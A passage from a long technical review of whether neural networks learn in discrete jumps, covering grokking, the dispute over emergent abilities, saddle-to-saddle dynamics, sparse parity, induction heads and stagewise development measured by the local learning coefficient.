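A linear model that receives a and b as separate tokens cannot learn the full addition table. Its score for a candidate answer c is f_c(a) + g_c(b), where the first term depends only on a and the second only on b. Over the whole table, the scores of the right answers have the same total as the scores of the answers that are one too high, because each total contains every f_c(a) and every g_c(b) exactly once. The right answer therefore can't have the higher score in every cell. A network that gets the whole table right must combine a and b in some other way. Nanda and colleagues found that combination in their network's weights, and removing it made the network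 perform worse than guessing.

The loss curves also differ. In the basic version of Levi's model, the test loss falls at a rate proportional to the current training loss, so it falls fastest at the start. In Nanda's run, the test loss stayed high and flat for 8,000 epochs before it dropped, and in the best-known run by Power and colleagues, it rose for a long time before falling. Applying a tolerance to a steadily shrinking error can't produce either curve, so the accuracy plots look alike for different reasons. This reply supports the discrete-learning claim only on unity, because the structure in Nanda's network formed gradually.

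### The dispute over emergent abilities

Thresholds were also central to a dispute about large language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued in reply that most of the apparent jumps came from how researchers scored the models.

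For example, suppose a model has to produce a five-digit answer and its chance of getting each digit right is independent of the others. The chance of getting all five right is the per-digit accuracy raised to the fifth power:

| Accuracy per digit | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.00001 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

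When per-digit accuracy on a five-digit answer rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the model gets two more digits right on average, and the same is true when it rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If only fully correct answers count, the model seems to learn almost nothing during the first rise and a great deal during the second.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits seemed to jump with model size. When they rescored the same outputs by edit distance, roughly the number of digits that must change to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model did better than chance. A small test can easily miss this, because a model with 25% accuracy per digit gets all five digits right about once in 1,000 problems and would probably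 score zero on a test of 100.

They then examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. Over 92% of the emergent abilities previously identified there appeared under just two scores, one that requires an exact match and one that counts only whether the model's top choice is correct. For the LaMDA family of models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities. They also created apparent jumps in image-processing networks by choosing strict enough scores.

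Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different digits aren't independent, which limits their argument. In the extreme case where a model gets either all the digits right or all of them wrong, the chance of a fully correct answer equals the per-digit accuracy, so the strict score rises no more sharply than per-digit accuracy does. Edit distance is also an odd measure of arithmetic, because if the right answer is 5,000, it scores 9,000 as nearly correct and 4,999 as completely wrong. A strict score can make smooth progress look sudden, but this doesn't show that the underlying progress is always smooth.

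The strongest evidence on the other side is in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, and compared them by their loss on the training text instead of by size. On two exam-style tests (MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese) and on school mathematics problems, models of every size scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. On the two exams, the turning point remained when they measured the probability of the right answer instead of accuracy. The Brier score began to improve earlier, but they argue that this need not mean better performance on the task.

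This is better evidence of a late start than of a jump, since performance climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2. Plotting performance against loss also makes the climb look faster than it was, because equal reductions in loss take more training as the loss gets lower.

Other replies are less conclusive. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, rejects the idea that emergent abilities "evaporate" under better scores, and points to tasks that still show discontinuities, including modular arithmetic and some kinds of translation. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same point, so the change is unlikely to be an artefact of one score. However, some of these measures, such as word length and vocabulary, describe the text a model produces, so they don't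 show what changed inside the model.

In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues accept that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, because sharp changes also appear in continuous scores, in the loss on single examples and in internal representations. They consider it an open question which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms.

The original dispute has little direct bearing on whether a network learns in jumps, because it compared finished models of different sizes. The largest GPT-3 model was also 26 times the size of the next largest, so even a gradual improvement could look like a jump between them.

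### How the time axis changes the picture

The horizontal axis can create an apparent jump even if the score is continuous. Xu and colleagues note that researchers commonly plot grokking on a logarithmic axis, which makes late events look much shorter than early ones. The effect on the three phases of Nanda's run, counted from epoch 1 to the end of cleanup at epoch 14,000, is large:

| Phase | Epochs | Share of a linear axis | Share of a logarithmic axis |
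|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 1 to 1,400 | 10% | 76% |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | 57% | 20% |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | 33% | 4% |

Test loss drops during cleanup. The drop spans up to a third of the run on a linear time axis, but looks almost vertical on a logarithmic one.

A logarithmic axis can even make a plateau appear where there is none. Suppose a loss halves every 100,000 steps from the start of training. On a linear axis, it falls fastest at the beginning and then levels off. On a logarithmic axis from step 1 to 1,000,000, it looks flat for the first two-thirds of the width, which ends at step 10,000. The loss is still at 93% of its starting value there, and it falls to 0.1% in the remaining third. The test loss in ridge regression falls in much the same way once the model has fitted its training data.

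A linear time axis has the opposite bias. In a run of a million steps, a change from step 100 to step 1,000 takes up less than a thousandth of the axis, so it looks instantaneous even though it lasted nine times as long as all the training before it.

Comparing the change with plain exponential decay, which has no jump, helps reduce the problem. An exponentially shrinking loss goes from 90% to 10% of its starting value while the number of steps grows about 22-fold. Nanda's cleanup phase ends at about 1.5 times the epoch at which it began, so the axis alone can't explain the drop in loss. In the famous run by Power and colleagues, accuracy climbed over roughly a tenfold increase in steps, which isn't much sharper than exponential decay, and measuring accuracy exaggerates sharpness.

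### Checks for a claim of discrete learning

Zhao proposes testing claims of emergence by changing the score, the subset of problems and the prompt, and by looking for a mechanism. A claim of discrete learning needs three more checks, on the time axis, on individual runs and on half-learned states. A jump should count as discrete learning only if it passes all of these:

- It appears in a continuous score, such as the loss or the probability of the right answer, and the test set is large enough to detect low accuracy. Levi's student fails here.
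- On a linear time axis, the loss has a plateau followed by a drop, and the drop doesn't simply follow a change in the learning rate. Ridge regression fails this check.
- It appears within a single type of problem. Suppose half the problems in a test are easy and half are hard. Accuracy on the easy ones falls from 70% to 60% to 50% and then stays there, while accuracy on the hard ones rises steadily from 10% to 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. The average stays at 40% for three readings and then starts to climb, although nothing new happened on the hard problems.
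- It doesn't depend on one form of prompt. Examples in a prompt can show a language model what the task is, so a sudden gain may reflect better use of the examples and not a new ability.
- It occurs in most individual runs, since random seeds change the timing. An average over runs can hide real jumps, and a single run can show one by accident.
- Researchers can find the part of the network responsible, show that it formed at the time of the jump, and remove the ability by ablating it while leaving other abilities intact.
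- Half-formed versions of that part are brief. Nanda's network, which mixed its two solutions for thousands of epochs, fails this check.

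## Why learning several interdependent parts gives a plateau and then a drop

A loss curve can plateau and then drop, even on a linear time axis, when a network's output depends on the product of two weights. Changing one weight then affects the output in proportion to the size of the other. If both start small, changing either has little effect, so gradient descent barely moves them at first. A model with just two weights shows both the plateau and the drop, and we can solve it exactly.

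### Two weights and one target

Suppose a model has to output the number a, and its output is the product of two weights, u and v. The loss is ½(a − uv)². Gradient descent with very small steps changes the weights at the rates

du/dt = v(a − uv) and dv/dt = u(a − uv)

where t is training time. If u and v start equal, they stay equal, and the output w = uv follows

dw/dt = 2w(a − w)

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population growing towards a limit. The output grows slowly at first because w is small, fastest when w is half of a, and slowly again at the end because little error remains. A model with only one weight and the loss ½(a − w)² follows dw/dt = a − w, so it learns fastest at the start. The table compares the two models when a is 1.

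| Time | One weight, starting at 0 | Product, starting at 0.001 | Product, starting at 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.003 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Starting from 0.001, the product reaches the halfway point at time 3.45 and takes 2.20 to rise from 10% to 90%. Starting from 0.000001, it reaches the halfway point at 6.91, but the rise still takes 2.20. The single weight also takes 2.20, so multiplication delays the change without making it faster. The drop in loss looks more sudden after a longer wait only because it takes up less of the plot. The rise takes up 48% of the time needed to reach 90% in the first run and 27% in the second.

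Learning continues throughout the plateau. While w is small, it doubles about every 0.35 units of time, so its logarithm rises in a straight line. But a tenfold increase in w, from 0.001 to 0.01, lowers the loss by less than 2%.

With more factors, the wait depends much more on the starting point. If the output is the product of three equal weights, it takes about 9 units of time to get halfway when it starts at 0.001, and about 99 when it starts at 0.000001. The rise from 10% to 90% takes about 2.0 units in both cases.

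### When the wait disappears

Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this mutual amplification "dynamical feedback" and argue that it explains many sudden changes in larger networks. It also has a condition that is easy to overlook. Gradient descent keeps u² − v² constant, so if C is that difference at the start, the output follows

dw/dt = √(C² + 4w²) · (a − w)

With C = 0, this is the logistic equation. If u starts at 1 and v at 0, then C is 1, and the output rises from zero immediately, without a plateau. The two weights are still interdependent, since deleting either one would reduce the output to zero. A plateau therefore requires both parts to start small as well as work together. Nam and colleagues connect a large imbalance between layers with lazy training, in which the larger layer barely changes and nearly all the learning happens in the smaller one.

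Weight decay also lengthens the wait. If it shrinks u and v at a rate λ, the equation becomes dw/dt = 2w(a − λ − w), which is the same as learning a smaller target, a − λ. If λ is larger than a, the product never grows. In the grokking experiments, stronger weight decay usually made networks generalise sooner, but those networks had a memorised solution to remove. This model has none, so weight decay only slows learning.

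The same equation shows how a network can learn several things in stages. Nam and colleagues analysed a model with a separate pair of weights for each input feature. Each pair follows its own S-curve, and features that contribute more strongly to the answer are learned first. If two features have targets of 1 and 0.5, and the product of each pair's weights starts at 0.001, the weaker feature is 10% learned at time 4.02, before the stronger one reaches 90% at 4.55. If both products start at 0.000001, the stronger feature reaches 90% at 8.01 and the weaker one doesn't reach 10% until 10.93, which leaves a clear plateau between them. Whether the curves overlap or form separate steps therefore depends on the size of the starting weights.

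### From single weights to matrices

Real networks multiply matrices, which are tables of weights, and the plateau then depends on the target's rank. The rank is the number of independent patterns needed to build a matrix. A matrix of rank 1 resembles a multiplication table, because the entry in row i and column j is a_i·b_j for two lists of numbers, a and b. Suppose a model tries to match such a target with two lists of its own, u and v. For squared loss, u changes at the rate

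du/dt = (v·b)a − (v·v)u

where v·b is the sum of the products of matching entries and measures how far v overlaps with b. The first term moves u towards a, but only as fast as v already overlaps with b. The second term shrinks u. The rule for v is the mirror image.

Two random lists of 100 numbers typically point in almost unrelated directions, with an overlap about a tenth of its maximum size. Most of what u and v contain at the start is therefore irrelevant, and the loss falls a little as this irrelevant part shrinks away. The loss then plateaus while the small relevant parts strengthen each other, and then it drops.

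Simulations of plain gradient descent produce this curve for targets of rank 1 and rank 10, with a longer plateau for rank 10. For a 100 by 100 target of full rank, the plateau disappears and the loss falls quickly before slowing into a long tail. A full set of 100 random lists overlaps with every pattern in the target, so every pattern gets a useful gradient from the start. The model also learns different patterns at different times, so the separate drops merge into one slope.

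The full-rank result depends on the starting values and the training method. If all the lists started close to zero, both terms in the equation would be tiny whatever the rank, and a plateau would return. A plateau also returned in simulated full-rank runs with Adam, on which AdamW is based. Language models are usually trained with Adam or a close relative, so results for plain gradient descent may understate how often plateaus occur in their training.

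### Moving from one saddle to the next

In the two-weight model, the loss has no slope in any direction when u and v are both zero, but this is not its lowest point. The loss falls if u and v grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs. Such a point is a saddle. A network with small starting weights begins near a saddle and stays there until its weights have grown enough for it to move away.

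Training may lead from there to another saddle. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) describe this pattern in general in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*. The network escapes the first saddle in a direction that corresponds to a very simple solution, and the loss drops. If that solution can't fit the data, the network approaches a second saddle, where it fits the data as well as a solution that simple can. It then escapes towards a slightly more complex solution, and so on. Researchers first found this sequence in linear networks, which have no activation function, and later in shallow nonlinear ones.

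For deep ReLU networks, the proof covers only the escape from the first saddle. Bantzis and colleagues proved that, in the fastest escape direction, the weight matrices in deeper layers are close to rank 1. In layer ℓ, the largest singular value exceeds every other by a factor that grows at least in proportion to ℓ^(1/4). They also constructed a dataset for which the first layer has rank 2, so the network's first step need not be the simplest possible in every layer. They conjecture that later escapes follow the same pattern, each adding a little complexity.

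Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, worked out how long the first plateau lasts in deep networks with smooth activation functions. They let the first r layers start with small weights of size ε, while the others start at an ordinary size. Up to a constant factor, the time to escape is:

- 1/Γ if one layer is small;
- ln(1/ε)/Γ if two layers are small;
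- 1/(Γ·ε^(r−2)) if three or more layers are small.

Γ measures how strongly each input, taken alone, correlates with the correct output. Halving the starting size of the small layers doubles the escape time if there are three of them and quadruples it if there are four. Adding layers of ordinary size changes the escape time only by a constant factor. In experiments on the MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the escape times closely followed the predicted pattern.

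Rawal and DeWeese also studied targets that combine several features. They proved that all the features begin to grow together during the first escape, in proportions fixed by the target and the data, rather than one at a time with a drop for each. Near the saddle, a network with a single output behaves almost like a linear model and can respond only to the combined signal from all the features. One escape can therefore involve several features, each only partly learned.

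This proof covers training only up to the first escape, so the network might still learn the rest of each feature separately. A network with several outputs could also receive several distinct signals at the start. The theory also requires Γ > 0, so it doesn't cover tasks in which no single input gives any information about the answer.

### Sparse parity and hidden progress

Sparse parity is one such task. The input is a string of n random bits, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of k of them, where k is much smaller than n. The network must learn from examples which k bits matter. With 50 bits and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of three. A rule that multiplies two of the right bits and ignores the third is correct only half the time. Every other wrong set of bits has the same accuracy, so accuracy does not indicate whether a guess is close.

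In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on this task, including MLPs, transformers and even single neurons with unusual activation functions. Every kind could learn the task for up to 30 bits and k up to 4. Each training step used new random examples, so the networks had no fixed training set to memorise, but almost all of them still went through a long plateau with errors near 50% before improving rapidly. With a limited training set and weight decay, the researchers could also produce grokking.

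In histograms covering a million trials, no run finished in much less than the usual time. This is evidence against the network searching at random for the right bits, because some runs of a random search would get lucky early, and success would be most likely on the very first attempt. Runs that began with the same weights also took similar times even when they trained on different examples, which suggests that the starting weights largely determine the course of training.

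The first gradient already separates the input bits the network needs from the irrelevant ones. For example, a single ReLU neuron with five input bits and a weight of 1 on each could never compute the product of bits 1 and 2 by itself. But it can be trained toward that target with the loss −y·ŷ, where y is the correct answer and ŷ is the neuron's output. Averaged over all 32 possible inputs, the first training step raises the weights on bits 1 and 2 at a rate of 3/16 and lowers the other three at a rate of 1/16.

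The gradient on a bit's weight depends on the answer multiplied by that bit. This is a product of k − 1 bits if the bit is relevant, because it cancels out of the answer, and k + 1 bits if it is irrelevant. The neuron is active when most of the bits are positive, which correlates more strongly with products of fewer bits. Barak and colleagues call this difference in correlation a Fourier gap. In their simplest setting, it shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2), and detecting it takes roughly n^(k−1) examples. In small batches, noise therefore hides the signal, and the network has to accumulate it over many steps.

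To see this build-up, they tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It grew steadily throughout the plateau, and it grew differently when they trained a network on random answers. Nanda and colleagues took the idea of progress measures from this parity research.

Barak and colleagues also proved that the plateau occurs in an idealised network. This network multiplies k weighted sums, each computed from a separate block of bits that contains one relevant bit. The average gradient on one relevant weight is the product of the other relevant weights, so the feedback is the same as in the two-weight model but with k factors. For k of at least 3, they proved that the share of training time spent above 49% error approaches 100% as the blocks get larger.

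Two of their other networks, MLPs with 100 or 1,000 neurons that raise their input to the power k, had no plateau. Their error fell steadily from the start, even though the task was the same and each bit was just as useless on its own for predicting the answer. The plateau therefore depends on the network as well as the task.

### Nanda's argument about circuits made of parts

Nanda and Lieberum argued in 2022 that the same feedback should make whole circuits form suddenly. If a circuit needs two parts, improving either one does little for the loss while the other is poor, so the gradients on both are weak at first. As each part begins to form, the other becomes more useful, so both gradients strengthen and learning speeds up. Their main example was the induction head, an attention head that helps a language model continue repeated text by using information from a head in an earlier layer.

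The argument raises a problem of its own, because two parts with no value on their own would never begin to form. Nanda and Lieberum considered three explanations:

- The random starting weights already contain rough versions of the parts, which training strengthens.
- The weights drift at random until the parts happen to fit together.
- One part is useful for some other purpose and forms first, as a patch of light-sensitive skin might come before the lens of an eye.

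They thought the first explanation accounted for most cases. The third can't account for all of them, because their network also formed the two-head circuit on sequences of random tokens, where knowing the previous token doesn't help unless a second head uses it. But a head that attends evenly to all earlier tokens already passes on a little information about the previous one, which the second head may be able to start learning from.

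They used this argument to predict that large models go through many phase changes during training, one for each circuit, which average out to a smooth loss. Experiments on small models gave some support. When a transformer learned to add five-digit numbers, the loss on each of the answer's six digits had its own phase change, and the order varied between runs. With fifteen-digit numbers, there were sixteen phase changes. They labelled the extension to larger models as speculation.

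### Do the parts have to be useless alone?

The argument works only if "useless" means "almost useless". In the two-weight model, if u and v both start at exactly zero, neither ever moves. If they start at any small positive value, each gives the other a small gradient, and the size of that gradient determines how long the plateau lasts. In sparse parity, a partial set of bits doesn't help predict the answer, but the gradient still favours each correct bit. Whenever gradient descent finds such a circuit without relying on luck, its parts must have had some value together, however small, before the loss visibly improved.

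This weakens the all-or-nothing part of the discrete-learning claim. In both examples, the network improves continuously from the first step, but the loss is a poor measure of that improvement, so the network appears to go from having learned nothing to having learned everything. The network also passes through half-learned states. In the two-weight model, w takes every value between 0 and 1, and when the output reaches 0.5, the loss has already fallen by three-quarters from its initial value.

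Composition doesn't guarantee a phase change either. A product with one large weight has no plateau, and neither do the full-rank matrices or the wide parity networks. Nanda and Lieberum's argument is convincing for parts that all start small and have no good substitutes elsewhere in the network. The second condition may often not hold in a large language model, which has many heads and neurons that could serve as a rough first version of almost any part. Its circuits might then start improving early, without a visible plateau. Later in training, a new circuit might also use parts that are already strong, which resembles starting with u = 1 and v = 0.

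### Does an S-curve mean one indivisible unit?

Counting the S-curves in a training run doesn't show how many things the network learned. The two-weight model gives one S-curve, but a researcher could describe what it learned as one number or two weights. Neither weight is a unit of knowledge in any useful sense, and the output can take any value on the way to its target.

Several phase changes can also overlap in the total loss curve. Nanda and Lieberum trained a small transformer on sequences containing one number of at least 10, which it had to repeat at the end. The solution consists of ten separate rules, one for each such number. Each rule had its own phase change, but all ten happened at about the same time because the rules were equally difficult and equally common, so the steps in the total loss were less visible than they were for addition. Rawal and DeWeese found a stronger form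 of overlap, in which the network's features have to begin growing together.

One skill can also produce several curves. The transformer's loss on five-digit addition, which a person would probably call a single skill, fell in a separate step for each digit. These steps may not correspond to separate circuits, because the rule for carrying a 1 is the same in every column and the network might reuse part of its computation. An S-curve for one digit shows when the network became good at that digit, but not whether it learned a new circuit then or connected an existing one to a new position.

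## Induction heads and other sudden changes in small language models

An induction head is an attention head that responds to a repeated token by raising the logit of the token that followed it earlier in the text. Nanda and Lieberum used it as their main example of a circuit with interdependent parts, and its formation is also the best-documented sudden change in language models.

### How two heads complete a repeated name

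Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and the token "Mrs" later appears again. To predict "Dursley" (treated here as one token), two attention heads in different layers have to cooperate:

- The previous-token head, in an earlier layer, copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "Dursley" then also contains the information that "Mrs" came just before.
- The induction head, in a later layer, starts from the second "Mrs" and attends to positions that "Mrs" came just before. It finds "Dursley" and raises that token's logit.

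Without the previous-token head, the later head could match the second "Mrs" to the first one, but not to the name after it.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, so it doesn't depend on memorised phrases. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The rule can also lead to wrong predictions. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears, and models got worse at predicting "Potter" there once they had induction heads.

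### A sudden gain in in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 transformers through one training run each. The small models had one to six layers, with or without MLPs, and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion weights. The researchers measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, as the drop in loss from the 50th token of a passage to the 500th.

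In models with more than one layer, the difference in loss between positions 50 and 500 was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. By 5 billion tokens it was about 0.4, and it stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the right token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the total loss briefly fell faster, which left a small bump in the loss curve. Ordinary one-layer models, which have no earlier layer for a previous-token head, showed none of these changes.

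The window took up only 1% to 2% of training for the large models. Olsson and colleagues could not time the change precisely in those models, because they saved copies only each time the number of steps doubled, and the window is one doubling wide. They had 200 evenly spaced copies of each small model, and in these the change came between about 1 and 3 billion tokens, a fifth of the run. The learning rate was still rising for part of that time, but that can't fully explain the change, because one-layer models had no bump. The timing also depends on the training text. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that induction heads emerge more slowly when the context is longer.

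### Which evidence is causal

The shared timing is only correlational evidence that induction heads produce in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues point out that the models might have learned at that moment to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful circuits together.

To test the connection, they changed the architecture so that a head could match on a blend of each token and the one before it, removing the need for a separate previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual.

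Olsson and colleagues also ablated individual heads in the small models. In models without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with MLPs, the ablations showed that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but only suggested that they account for most of it. For the large models, the researchers had no ablations and relied mainly on correlations. They also found heads in the 13-billion-weight model that copy random sequences and also do more abstract matching, such as attending to the corresponding word in a translation.

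*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds causal evidence from somewhat larger models, which had to learn patterns in artificial token sequences from context. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. These larger models therefore need induction heads for some in-context learning, but these tests don't measure how much in-context learning in ordinary text depends on those heads.

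Induction heads form suddenly, as the discrete-learning claim predicts. In small models they also largely fit the claim that a concept is learned as a unit, because researchers can find a reusable computation and remove it. The evidence for all-or-nothing learning is weaker, since some in-context learning existed before the window. The gain during the window was also small. Loss late in a passage fell by only about 0.25 relative to loss early in it, while a model that gave equal probability to all 65,536 tokens in the vocabulary would have a loss of about 11.1.

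### Sudden grammar in a masked language model

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, a masked language model, which predicts hidden words from the words on both sides. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. If the hidden word is "nests" in "builds ugly nests", one head may attend to its adjective, "ugly", and another to the verb, "builds". Chen and colleagues call this specialisation syntactic attention structure, and measured it by how often the best heads linked grammatically related words.

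In runs with three random seeds, almost all of this structure appeared in a brief window at the start of a steep drop in loss spanning 20,000–30,000 steps. Later in the same drop, the models began to improve on BLiMP, which tests whether they prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. Chen and colleagues also found the jumps when they used continuous scores, and when they plotted the results against the size of the weights instead of training steps.

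Chen and colleagues tested whether the structure matters by training models with a penalty on attention between grammatically related words. These models showed neither jump clearly, and after 100,000 steps they scored 67% on BLiMP, compared with 74% for ordinary models. They conclude that the structure is necessary for complex grammar. The scores support a weaker conclusion, because guessing would give 50%, so the penalised models kept about 70% of the ordinary models' advantage over guessing.

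Rewarding the structure throughout training raised the loss from 1.77 to 2.39 and left the BLiMP score at 74%. Penalising it for only the first 3,000 steps lowered the loss slightly, to 1.75, although this benefit faded with longer training. When the penalty continued, the loss dropped at around step 6,000 instead, and Chen and colleagues attribute this to a competing strategy. Models that had already gone through this drop could no longer acquire the usual structure suddenly, even after the penalty ended.

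The structure clearly forms suddenly, as the claim requires, but it isn't a single unit, because different heads handle different relations and the measure averages over them. There is also some evidence that learning it isn't all-or-nothing. In the models rewarded for the structure, grammar scores began to climb before it had finished forming, so a partial version was already useful. The models penalised for the structure ended with a loss 0.25 higher than ordinary ones, which gives a rough idea of how much it contributes.

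### Finding stages from the shape of the loss

Olsson's and Chen's groups knew which structures to look for. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues tried to find stages of training without choosing a skill in advance. They used the local learning coefficient, which measures how precisely a network's weights have to be set.

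Imagine changing a trained network's weights slightly in every possible way, and keeping only the changes that raise the loss by less than a small tolerance, ε. A stricter tolerance leaves fewer acceptable settings, and the coefficient describes how quickly they run out. If V(ε) is the volume of acceptable settings, then for small ε

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ

where λ is the local learning coefficient and c is a constant. (The full formula can include a slowly changing logarithmic factor.)

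With one weight w and a loss of w², λ is 1/2, so making the loss tolerance 100 times stricter makes the acceptable range of w 10 times narrower. A loss of w⁴ is flatter near zero, so λ is 1/4 and the same change makes the range only about 3 times narrower. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. A lower λ therefore indicates a simpler solution, in which the weights can vary more without raising the loss much.

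The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which predicts jumps in Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner considers every possible setting of the weights and favours those that best explain the data. *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* (Järviniemi, 2024) describes a choice between excellent solutions that need precise weights and mediocre ones that tolerate changes. With n training examples, the learner favours the solution that roughly minimises nL + λ·ln n, where L is the solution's average loss and λ is its coefficient.

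Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simpler one but a coefficient 10 higher. The two tie at about 9,100 examples. With 8,000 examples, the formula favours the simpler solution by more than 10,000 to 1, and with 10,000 it favours the more accurate one by more than 2,000 to 1. Gradient descent, however, moves one set of weights in small steps and may never reach the better solution. The theory is a reason to look for stages in ordinary training, but it doesn't prove they exist.

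Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer with about 3 million weights on ordinary text. They estimated the coefficient throughout training and drew a boundary wherever its curve levelled off.

| Training steps | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | It starts using token positions and learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
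| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads form |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| After 17,000 | No significant changes found |

The stages overlap more than the table suggests. Previous-token heads kept strengthening while the induction heads formed. The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to work together before step 6,500, when neither the model's outputs nor its attention patterns showed any sign of the circuit. Some heads began attending more to the previous token while the model was learning common sequences, so they may have been useful before induction heads existed. This fits Nanda and Lieberum's suggestion that one part of a circuit can form first because it serves another purpose.

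A stage can also be long. Hoogland and colleagues trained a second transformer, with about 50,000 weights, to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. The model's in-context learning developed in a single stage, from step 1,000 to step 40,000.

Some of these changes are fairly sudden, but the stages don't meet the unity part of the claim. The first stage in the table, for example, covers many separate facts about which tokens follow which. The stages also don't measure share, because the method divides all of training into stages however the network learns. Hoogland and colleagues describe the match between stages and internal changes as rough, and call for work to establish a causal connection. They expect changes in larger models to be more gradual.

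### The dispute over the stages

Järviniemi's dialogue, published on the forum LessWrong, started a debate about these results. The main critic, a commenter who admitted knowing little about the theory, thought the phases were only roughly discrete and occurred because some parts of the model depend on others. A model can't learn common sequences well until it uses token positions, and it can't complete repeated patterns until it has a previous-token head. Each ability would then follow an S-curve that begins once the parts it needs are ready.

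The critic added that all known changes of this kind take up more than about 5% of training on a logarithmic axis. This is a weaker objection to calling them sudden than it seems, because in a run of a million steps, 5% of the logarithmic axis is a doubling of the step number. A change from step 10,000 to step 20,000 takes up that much of the axis but only 1% of the run. The window Olsson and colleagues found for large models is also one doubling, about 6% of a logarithmic axis.

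The critic's more serious objection was that networks would probably learn the behaviours that matter most for safety diffusely, across a large fraction of their weights. There might be no phase change, or a huge number of tiny ones of different sizes that blur together. In either case, finding a few clear stages in a small model would be little help in predicting dangerous behaviour in a large one.

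A mathematician from the group behind the study replied that the worry about too many phase changes was reasonable, and that the group addressed it by measuring the coefficient separately for parts of a network. The mathematician also explained that the group had chosen small models because it could check the results there with other methods. In 2023, the mathematician had predicted stages in which the coefficient would fall while the loss stayed about the same, and the group then found one such stage in the language model and two in the linear-rule model. The critic accepted that the theory had made correct predictions, but not that it had proved useful.

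The group continued this work. In the podcast episode *38.2*, Filan (2024) interviewed Hoogland about a refined version of the coefficient and a new circuit it had helped find in language models.

The successful prediction supports the theory but not the discrete-learning claim, because a falling coefficient means a network is becoming simpler, not that it has acquired a new unit of knowledge. The critic's explanation accounts for the order of the stages at least as well, without requiring the parts to be indivisible.

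### What happens inside a plateau

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) examined small transformers while their loss was barely falling. In the main task, the network receives 16 numbers and must output the first number, then the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. For example, an input beginning 3, 5, 16 requires an output beginning 3, 8, 4. The transformer had one layer and one attention head, and trained on new examples at every step.

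The network soon learned to copy the first number, but its loss then barely fell between steps 50 and 150. Early in this plateau, it tended to repeat a single token, and its internal representations at different positions were almost parallel. Meanwhile, the share of attention on the correct inputs rose gradually, well before the loss dropped.

Gopalani and Hu then showed that attention was the main bottleneck. Multiplying the attention on the correct inputs by 10 from the start of training shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened it. A network that started with the embeddings and attention weights of a fully trained network learned the rest without a significant plateau. Starting with only the trained MLP or only the trained embeddings made little difference.

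On this task, the loss fell suddenly, but the attention pattern had already partly formed during the plateau, so the learning was not all-or-nothing. The result gives some support to unity, since one identifiable component largely controlled the timing. It isn't evidence about share in language models, which learn far more than one task.

The same symptoms appear in language models. In OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights, the average similarity between representations at different positions fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. Gopalani and Hu found that similarity also rose early in training in four models from the open Pythia family. But the symptoms could have a different cause in language models, and this comparison does not identify a circuit that ended the plateau in them.

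### Sharp and gradual learning in the same network

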